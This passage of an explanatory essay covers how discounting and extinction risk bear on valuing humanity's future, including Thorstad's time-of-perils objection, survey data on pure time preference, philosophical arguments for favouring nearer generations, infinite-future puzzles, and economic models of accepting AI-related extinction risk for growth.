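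The implications for action are less clear. Wiblin would mostly disregard the world in which the risk keeps rising and plan for the safe one. Koehler put the same idea to Ord, who said it could well be right but was not a central argument of his book. Ord added that it helps only in choosing between projects aimed at the long term, since someone who wants to relieve suffering this year has no reason to care how many centuries follow.

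### Thorstad's objection

Ord believes that the risk changes over time. He thinks the present dangerous period can last only "a handful of centuries", because humanity will either destroy itself or get the risk under control. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. So the distant future can have a large expected value only if the risk soon falls a long way.

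The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this step in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He accepts a zero rate of pure time preference and adds up value across all future centuries, but argues that a high risk today makes survival less valuable. In the constant-risk model, if the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth four times as much as one century. Removing a trillionth of this century's risk would then be worth a trillionth of a century's value, or about ten months of one person's life. Lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

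Adding growth strengthens the case for reducing risk only a little when the risk is high. Suppose the value of a century rises with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, and let v be the value of the present century. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5v if the risk is 20% per century, and about 50,000v if it is 0.2%. The more valuable someone expects later centuries to be, the more a high estimate of the risk lowers the value of reducing it.

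Thorstad then considers what he calls the time of perils, in which the risk stays at r for N centuries and afterwards drops to a low level for good. If an action reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, its value is

f·v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f·r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹·V(safe)

V(safe) is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The part before the plus sign can never exceed v, so any astronomical value has to come from the other part, which shrinks exponentially as the dangerous period gets longer. With r at 20% and f at 10%, Thorstad's results include these:

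| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |

He compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. If both can expect a long and happy life afterwards, the first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second is almost certain to die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

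Everything then depends on whether the risk will fall, and Thorstad finds the arguments that it will weak. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser. In the podcast, he pointed out that concern for animals and the environment became part of ordinary morality within a generation, and Koehler replied that factory farming and climate change had both got worse. Greater unity among nations would help reduce the risk, since a country with 5% of the world's people now gets only 5% of the benefit of preventing extinction. But Thorstad observes that uniting the world would raise that country's incentive only twentyfold, which he thinks is orders of magnitude too little.

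Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a better argument using an economic model. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that allocates its resources well will spend more and more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that in this model the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists worry mainly about new technology. Real societies also don't allocate resources well, because each country would prefer the others to pay for everyone's safety.

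Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but they are a tiny part of Ord's one in six, and people could carry an engineered disease to Mars. (Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, which some pessimists consider the most likely way out.)

Critics who think the far future gets too much weight have sometimes relied on pure time preference. He also concludes that they don't need it if the risk is high and stays high, because h alone is then enough to make distant benefits small. They could accept everything in Ord's case against ρ and still give priority to people alive today.

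### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad's criticisms show that nobody has established that the risk will fall. But Weitzman's reasoning applies here too, and it requires only a small chance that it will. Suppose we are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and give a 1% chance to its dropping to one in a million after two centuries. If it does drop, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000v, so the expected value of the reduction is about 160v. That value is below v only if the chance of such a drop is less than about one in 18,000. It is hard to see how doubts about Aschenbrenner's model or the growth of wisdom could make us that confident that the risk won't fall.

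*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. If he is right, the case for preventing extinction doesn't have to rely on tiny probabilities.

The same reply cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that Stern's 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If we find 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%. Averaging the two rates first would give 0.4%. This is a fair correction to anyone who treats Stern's figure as settled. It is less useful to Ord, because 0.01% a year is only 1% per century, far below his estimate of one in six. Thorstad concludes that the case for preventing extinction is strongest for people who think the risk is low.

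In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a response to another of Thorstad's papers, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) questions whether the risk has to fall for the future to be enormously valuable. Even if humanity is doomed in the long run, very advanced technology might produce an immense amount of welfare in a short time. This is possible, but the growth would have to be extraordinarily fast. Thorstad calculates that cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth only about 60v, even if the value of a century rises with the cube of the number of centuries elapsed. Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to the non-zero chance of creating infinite value, but this settles the matter only for those who let any chance of an infinite gain outweigh everything else.

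The weak point in all these calculations is the lowest risk they assume. If the risk in the 1% case above drops to 0.01% per century instead of one in a million, the expected value falls from 160v to less than 2v, and we have no evidence to show which figure is more realistic. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that estimates of extreme warming depend almost entirely on researchers' starting assumptions, because the data hardly constrain the estimates. Estimates of how safe humanity could become have the same problem.

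In *How bad would human extinction be?*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities extended Ord's model to 20 combinations of risk and growth, and found that reducing risk had vast value in only some of them. The report added futures with several dangerous periods instead of one, in which getting through the present period is worth less because humanity might not survive the next. It also added persistence, meaning how long a reduction in risk lasts, and found that great value requires fairly high persistence, which may be implausible. For example, a treaty that halves the risk of nuclear war for 30 years and then lapses does not reduce h in the centuries that follow.

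## Disagreements that remain, 2021 to 2026

Ord writes in *The Precipice* that philosophers are "nearly unanimous" in rejecting a positive rate of pure time preference. Lloyd, who disagrees with them, supports Ord's remark with a footnote listing 25 works, from Sidgwick in 1907 to Ord's own book. But philosophers who publish arguments against discounting may not represent the rest, so it helps to ask specialists directly.

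### Asking the specialists

*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) compares philosophers' and economists' answers to the same questions. The researchers identified 46 philosophers with expertise in discounting and received answers from 29 of them in 2016 and 2017. The 197 economists had answered in 2014.

| Median answer | Philosophers | Economists |
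|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ, which the survey calls δ) | 0.075% | 0.5% |
| How fast extra consumption loses value (η) | 1.25 | 1 |
| Overall long-term discount rate (r) | 2.4% | 2.0% |

Only 14 of the philosophers would give a number for ρ. Nine of them chose zero, which is a clear majority but short of unanimity. The 0.075% median covers only the ten who gave both ρ and η, and the median for all 14 is zero.

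These answers don't clearly show how many respondents agree with Ord. Those who argued for a positive rate most often cited the risk of extinction, which Ord accepts as a reason to discount, so some of the other five may agree with him. But 15 of the 29 gave no figure for ρ, and many philosophers were uncomfortable with the whole framework. One wanted a positive rate that falls to zero over a few generations, citing the Confucian idea of "differentiated love". Ord's phrase describes the published literature better than it describes these answers. The economists were also divided. Their most common answer was zero, which a quarter of them chose.

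The gap between the philosophers' and economists' ρ made almost no difference to climate policy. Nesje and colleagues put each group's median ρ and η into an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's climate model. The estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $219 with the philosophers' figures and $227 with the economists'. The Ramsey formula shows roughly why. The economists forecast, on average, that consumption will grow by 1.7% a year. At that growth rate, the philosophers' discount rate is 0.075% + 1.25 × 1.7% and the economists' is 0.5% + 1 × 1.7%, both of which equal 2.2%. The philosophers' lower ρ gives future people more weight, but their higher η offsets this because future people will be richer.

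Individual philosophers disagreed much more than the medians suggest. Three of the ten combined ρ = 0 with η = 2, which gives a rate of 3.4% at the same growth and puts the damage from a tonne at only $112. Someone can therefore agree entirely with Ord about ρ and still want a carbon price half the median philosopher's.

When survival is at stake, the growth term no longer applies, so no such offset is available. A year of good life 500 years from now has 0.69 times the weight of one today at a pure time discount rate of 0.075%, and 0.08 times at 0.5%. If humanity lasted forever at its present size and standard of living, its whole future would count for as much as about 1,300 years at today's weight with the 0.075% rate, and 200 years with the 0.5% rate.

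### Duties to nearer generations

Most philosophers who defend favouring the near future start from the familiar idea that people owe more to those close to them, then ask whether closeness in time counts.

Lloyd wants to justify the intuition in his bunker case that we should stop the missile due in five days, not the deadlier one due in 70 years. He gives everyone a "region of moral concern", which is all the places and times they can still affect. Nobody can affect the past, so people who live later have smaller regions. The woman in the bunker and the people in the town threatened by the earlier missile share responsibility for almost everything that happens from next week onwards, while people in 70 years' time can do nothing about the decades in between. Lloyd thinks that sharing this responsibility creates a special obligation, much as friendship does.

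The step from sharing a burden with people to owing them more is doubtful. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, defend favouring the present but reject this reason for it. They imagine a divorced man who can rescue either his ex-wife or their daughter from a fire. He shares parental duties with his ex-wife and not with the daughter, yet he should obviously save the daughter. Lloyd avoids this result by counting the burdens that people could physically have, whether or not they have them. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people alive today would then owe each other more simply because they might have owned slaves, and so might have shared a duty to pay reparations. Lloyd's own account of "mere moral patients" implies that the argument also gives no reason to discount the suffering of beings without duties, such as animals.

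Beard and Kaczmarek's own argument is that people can help later generations but not earlier ones. Suppose a tunnel joins two collapsed mineshafts, and people can crawl through it only from A to B. A rescuer in A should favour the miners trapped in A, because those in B can get help from both sides. Similarly, only we can help people alive today, while people in 2100 will also be able to help each other. This is a fair point about poverty in 2100, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because if this generation lets humanity die out, nobody will be alive in 2100 to help.

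They conclude that favouring the present barely weakens the case for preventing extinction. That is right if the discount rate is small or declines over time, but not if it is a constant 1% a year.

In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen, who writes ρ as 𝛿, appeals to kinship instead. The next generation are our children and the one after that our grandchildren, and most people think close family come first. But this is a reason to favour only one's own relatives. A Norwegian is no more closely related to a stranger in Bangladesh today than to one born there in 2200, so kinship gives her no reason to help the first before the second.

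Mogensen answers that some decisions, such as those about climate change, belong to everyone alive. Suppose one parent's son, another parent's daughter, and a stranger to both parents are drowning, and the parents can save two of the three, but only by working together. Neither parent alone has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Humanity as a whole is in a similar position, because everyone in the next generation is somebody's child. Much of this argument depends on whether "everyone alive" can have reasons of its own, which Mogensen leaves open.

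None of these arguments shows that a death in 2500 is less bad than a death today. Lloyd limits his claim to duties, and Mogensen points out that he cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking that other people matter less. A person could accept both arguments and still agree with Ord about how much would be lost in extinction, but disagree with him about how much people now alive must give up to prevent it.

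Neither philosopher ends up with a constant yearly rate. Lloyd objects that any constant rate eventually makes one life today count for more than a billion later ones. At 1% a year, this takes about 2,080 years. Closeness only adds to what we owe everybody, so that general duty remains after closeness has faded.

Mogensen uses similar reasoning to limit the discount. At 1.5% a year, someone living 500 years from now would have 1/1,710 of the weight of someone living today. We could defend this only if we would also favor one of our own over 1,710 living strangers, which he finds excessive. Since humanity as a whole has no living strangers, he asks how we would treat human beings discovered on another planet. He thinks the weight should plausibly never fall below 1/500, apart from the discount for extinction risk. With that minimum, a large enough future population could still outweigh the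 present one.

Lloyd reaches the same fraction by a different argument. By one estimate he cites, work against engineered pandemics could add one future life, on average, for as little as $7, while saving a life with malaria nets costs about $3,500. The same money therefore buys 500 future lives or one present life, so nets are the better choice if distant people count for less than 1/500 as much as we do. Lloyd finds this reasonably plausible. But $7 is the low end of a range that runs up to $7,000, and at $7,000 nets are the better choice even without discounting.

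Even at a weight of 1/500, future people also count for a great deal in total. Lloyd quotes an estimate by Greaves and William MacAskill that at least 10¹⁵ people are still to come. If each counts 1/500 as much as a person today, together they would count for as much as two trillion people today, or 250 times the present population. How much we should spend on their behalf then depends mainly on how cheaply we can improve their chances.

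Discounting at a rate that isn't constant allows the same reversals as hyperbolic discounting. A government today might rightly choose to save 6,000 people in 2270 over 5,000 in 2200, and in 2199 its successor might rightly reverse the choice. Mogensen, like Greaves, does not demand consistency from a society whose members have all been replaced. Lloyd compares the problem to that of a man who sets up a museum to support his wife's archaeology, knowing that he will later be widowed and marry a cancer researcher. He has a reason now to write a charter that he cannot change, even though he will later have good reasons to want the money back.

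### Futures without end

Another argument is for discounting value itself. If ρ is zero and there is no last generation, total wellbeing may be infinite. A future in which every generation has one unit of wellbeing would then have the same total as one in which every generation has two, though the second is plainly better.

We could stop adding up and say instead that a future is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. But this can conflict with treating all generations alike:

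| Generation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | alternating for ever |
| Stream B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | alternating for ever |

Stream B is better than stream A for the first generation and the same for every other generation, so it ought to be better overall. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so we can turn A into B by rearranging which generation gets what. Someone who thinks that dates never matter should therefore call the two equally good.

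Allowing only finitely many generations to change places helps, but problems remain. Koopmans showed in 1960 that a few mild-looking conditions for ranking endless futures imply some impatience. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond showed that no complete ranking can treat generations alike, count every improvement, and avoid sudden jumps when wellbeing changes only slightly.

Russell (2022), in *Problems for Impartiality*, sets these technical results aside and looks for ethical ones. He imagines two planets threatened by a substance that will decay at some unknown time. If it decays early, only the first generation on each planet suffers. If it decays later, only the next two suffer, or the next four, and so on. Burying the substance would spare one planet, chosen at random, but on the other the suffering would start later and last twice as long. Whenever the substance decays, burying it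 doesn't change the number of people who suffer, yet it lowers each person's risk of suffering.

| Generations | Risk of suffering if left alone | Risk if buried |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 33% | 0% |
| 2nd and 3rd | 22% | 17% |
| 4th to 7th | 15% | 11% |
| 8th to 15th | 10% | 7% |

Burying the substance can't make things better if dates don't matter, because the number of victims is certain to be the same, yet it must make things better if reducing everybody's risk is always an improvement. Discounting removes this conflict because later suffering then counts for less, so burying is better on both grounds. The puzzle arises only if the generations never end, because with a last generation, burying the substance would push some suffering onto people who would otherwise have been safe.

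Russell also argues that impartiality makes it hard to turn down absurd bets. Suppose we must choose between a utopia that is certain to last a trillion trillion years and a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of one that lasts forever. An impartial person seems bound to take the gamble, since no finite gain can match even a tiny chance of an infinite one. With a constant positive ρ, an endless utopia has a finite value, so the certain utopia is the better choice.

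Very little discounting is enough for this. Russell suggests a rate as low as 0.0000001% a year, at which the weight takes almost 700 million years to fall by half. He concedes that the case for giving priority to the far future might survive such a rate, and says he doesn't know whether impartiality is true. Defenders of ρ therefore have a serious argument from endless futures, but it doesn't support a rate anywhere near 1%.

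Extinction risk can have some of the same effects. If h is constant, humanity's chance of lasting forever is zero. If population and standard of living are also steady, the expected total is finite. Burying Russell's substance also becomes better in the ordinary way, because some of the later victims will never exist.

But this works only if h stays high enough. If the risk of extinction started at one in six per century and halved every century, humanity would have about a 70% chance of never dying out, and the expected total would be infinite again. We also cannot use h to compare streams A and B, since humanity lasts for ever in both.

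### When the discount rate cancels out

The discount rate, ρ, makes no difference for some gambles with human survival. Ord came to this result through *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year for as long as it runs, with a 1% risk of extinction each year. Jones works out when to switch it off, and the answer does not depend on ρ.

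Ord showed that this holds much more generally. Let V be the value of the whole future, defined as the discounted sum of wellbeing from which the Ramsey formula is derived. Multiplying everyone's wellbeing by k at every date multiplies V by k, whatever the discount factors are.

Now suppose a risky technology gives humanity a chance s of surviving with everyone's wellbeing multiplied by k at every later date. Otherwise humanity dies out, which has a value of zero. The expected value of the gamble is

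s × kV + (1 − s) × 0 = skV

The gamble breaks even when skV = V, which means that

s = 1/k

V cancels, so the result doesn't depend on the discount rate or the size of the population. A technology that doubles wellbeing is worth up to a 50% risk of extinction, whether ρ is zero or 5%. One that makes life ten times better is worth up to a 90% risk, which Ord finds "a little disconcerting". He adds that a gamble can be better than nothing and still be a bad deal, just as someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a nearby shop sells it for a dollar.

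The result assumes that the improvement begins at once and multiplies wellbeing by the same k at every date. It also assumes that the gamble doesn't change the later population or the later risk of extinction, though that risk can follow any pattern. V must be positive and finite, so the formula doesn't apply to an endless future with an infinite total.

If the improvement comes late, ρ matters again, and a planner with a lower ρ should accept more risk to humanity's survival. Suppose that wellbeing doubles only after 100 years. With a constant population and ρ = 1%, the gamble is worth an extinction risk of up to about 27%. With ρ = 0 and a very long future, it is worth a risk of nearly 50%.

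Even when ρ cancels, people can disagree about k, which depends heavily on η. Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is now worth six times a year's consumption. Wellbeing keeps rising with consumption without limit if η = 1, but has a ceiling not far above today's level if η is 2 or more. The last column below applies Ord's formula to Jones's figures.

| η | Consumption when AI is switched off | Extinction risk accepted by then | Most risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
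|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 33% | anything short of certainty |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2% | 8% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is best not to switch the AI on at all, at any of these values of η. Jones notes that a large risk might be acceptable even at a high η if AI also made people live much longer, because its benefits would then consist of extra years of life, which don't lose their value the way consumption does.

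Jones's model compares taking the risk with giving up the technology for good. Ord observes that people who worry about AI mostly want to develop it more slowly and carefully, and the value of doing so does depend on the discount rate. Suppose a technology would permanently double wellbeing at a 10% risk of extinction, and waiting would cut the risk to 5%. Going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times as much as a future at today's level of wellbeing. Waiting means living at today's level for a while and then having a 95% chance of the doubled level. If x is the discount factor at the end of the wait and the population is constant, waiting is worth (1 − x) + 1.9x, which is more than 1.8 when x is above 8/9.

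| Yearly discount on wellbeing | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 3% | 4 years |
| 1% | 12 years |
| 0.1% | 118 years |
| Zero | one-ninth of humanity's whole future |

The third row applies to a planner who rejects pure time discounting (ρ) but accepts Stern's extinction rate. Such a planner would wait ten times as long as one who discounts at 1%.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a commentary that borrows Jones's title, reaches a similar conclusion for a short pause. Houlden assumed that AI would bring growth of 30% a year, and that a six-month pause would lower the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only if η was fairly low and, in addition, either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger reduction. In the other cases the delay cost more than the extra safety was worth. (In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error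 in a separate set of results, on the best length for a pause.)

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) lists a newer paper by Jones on how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. The discount rate matters for that question too, because the money is spent now, while the benefit of survival lasts as long as humanity does.

Impatience can also be a reason to speed up progress in general. Suppose faster progress brings every later development forward by a year, including humanity's end. People get better things sooner, but humanity lasts one year less. If ρ is zero, this is a loss. If ρ is high and life keeps improving, it counts as a gain, because the end is too far away to matter much. Ord finds this a troubling way to defend progress, since it benefits people now at the expense of those who come last.
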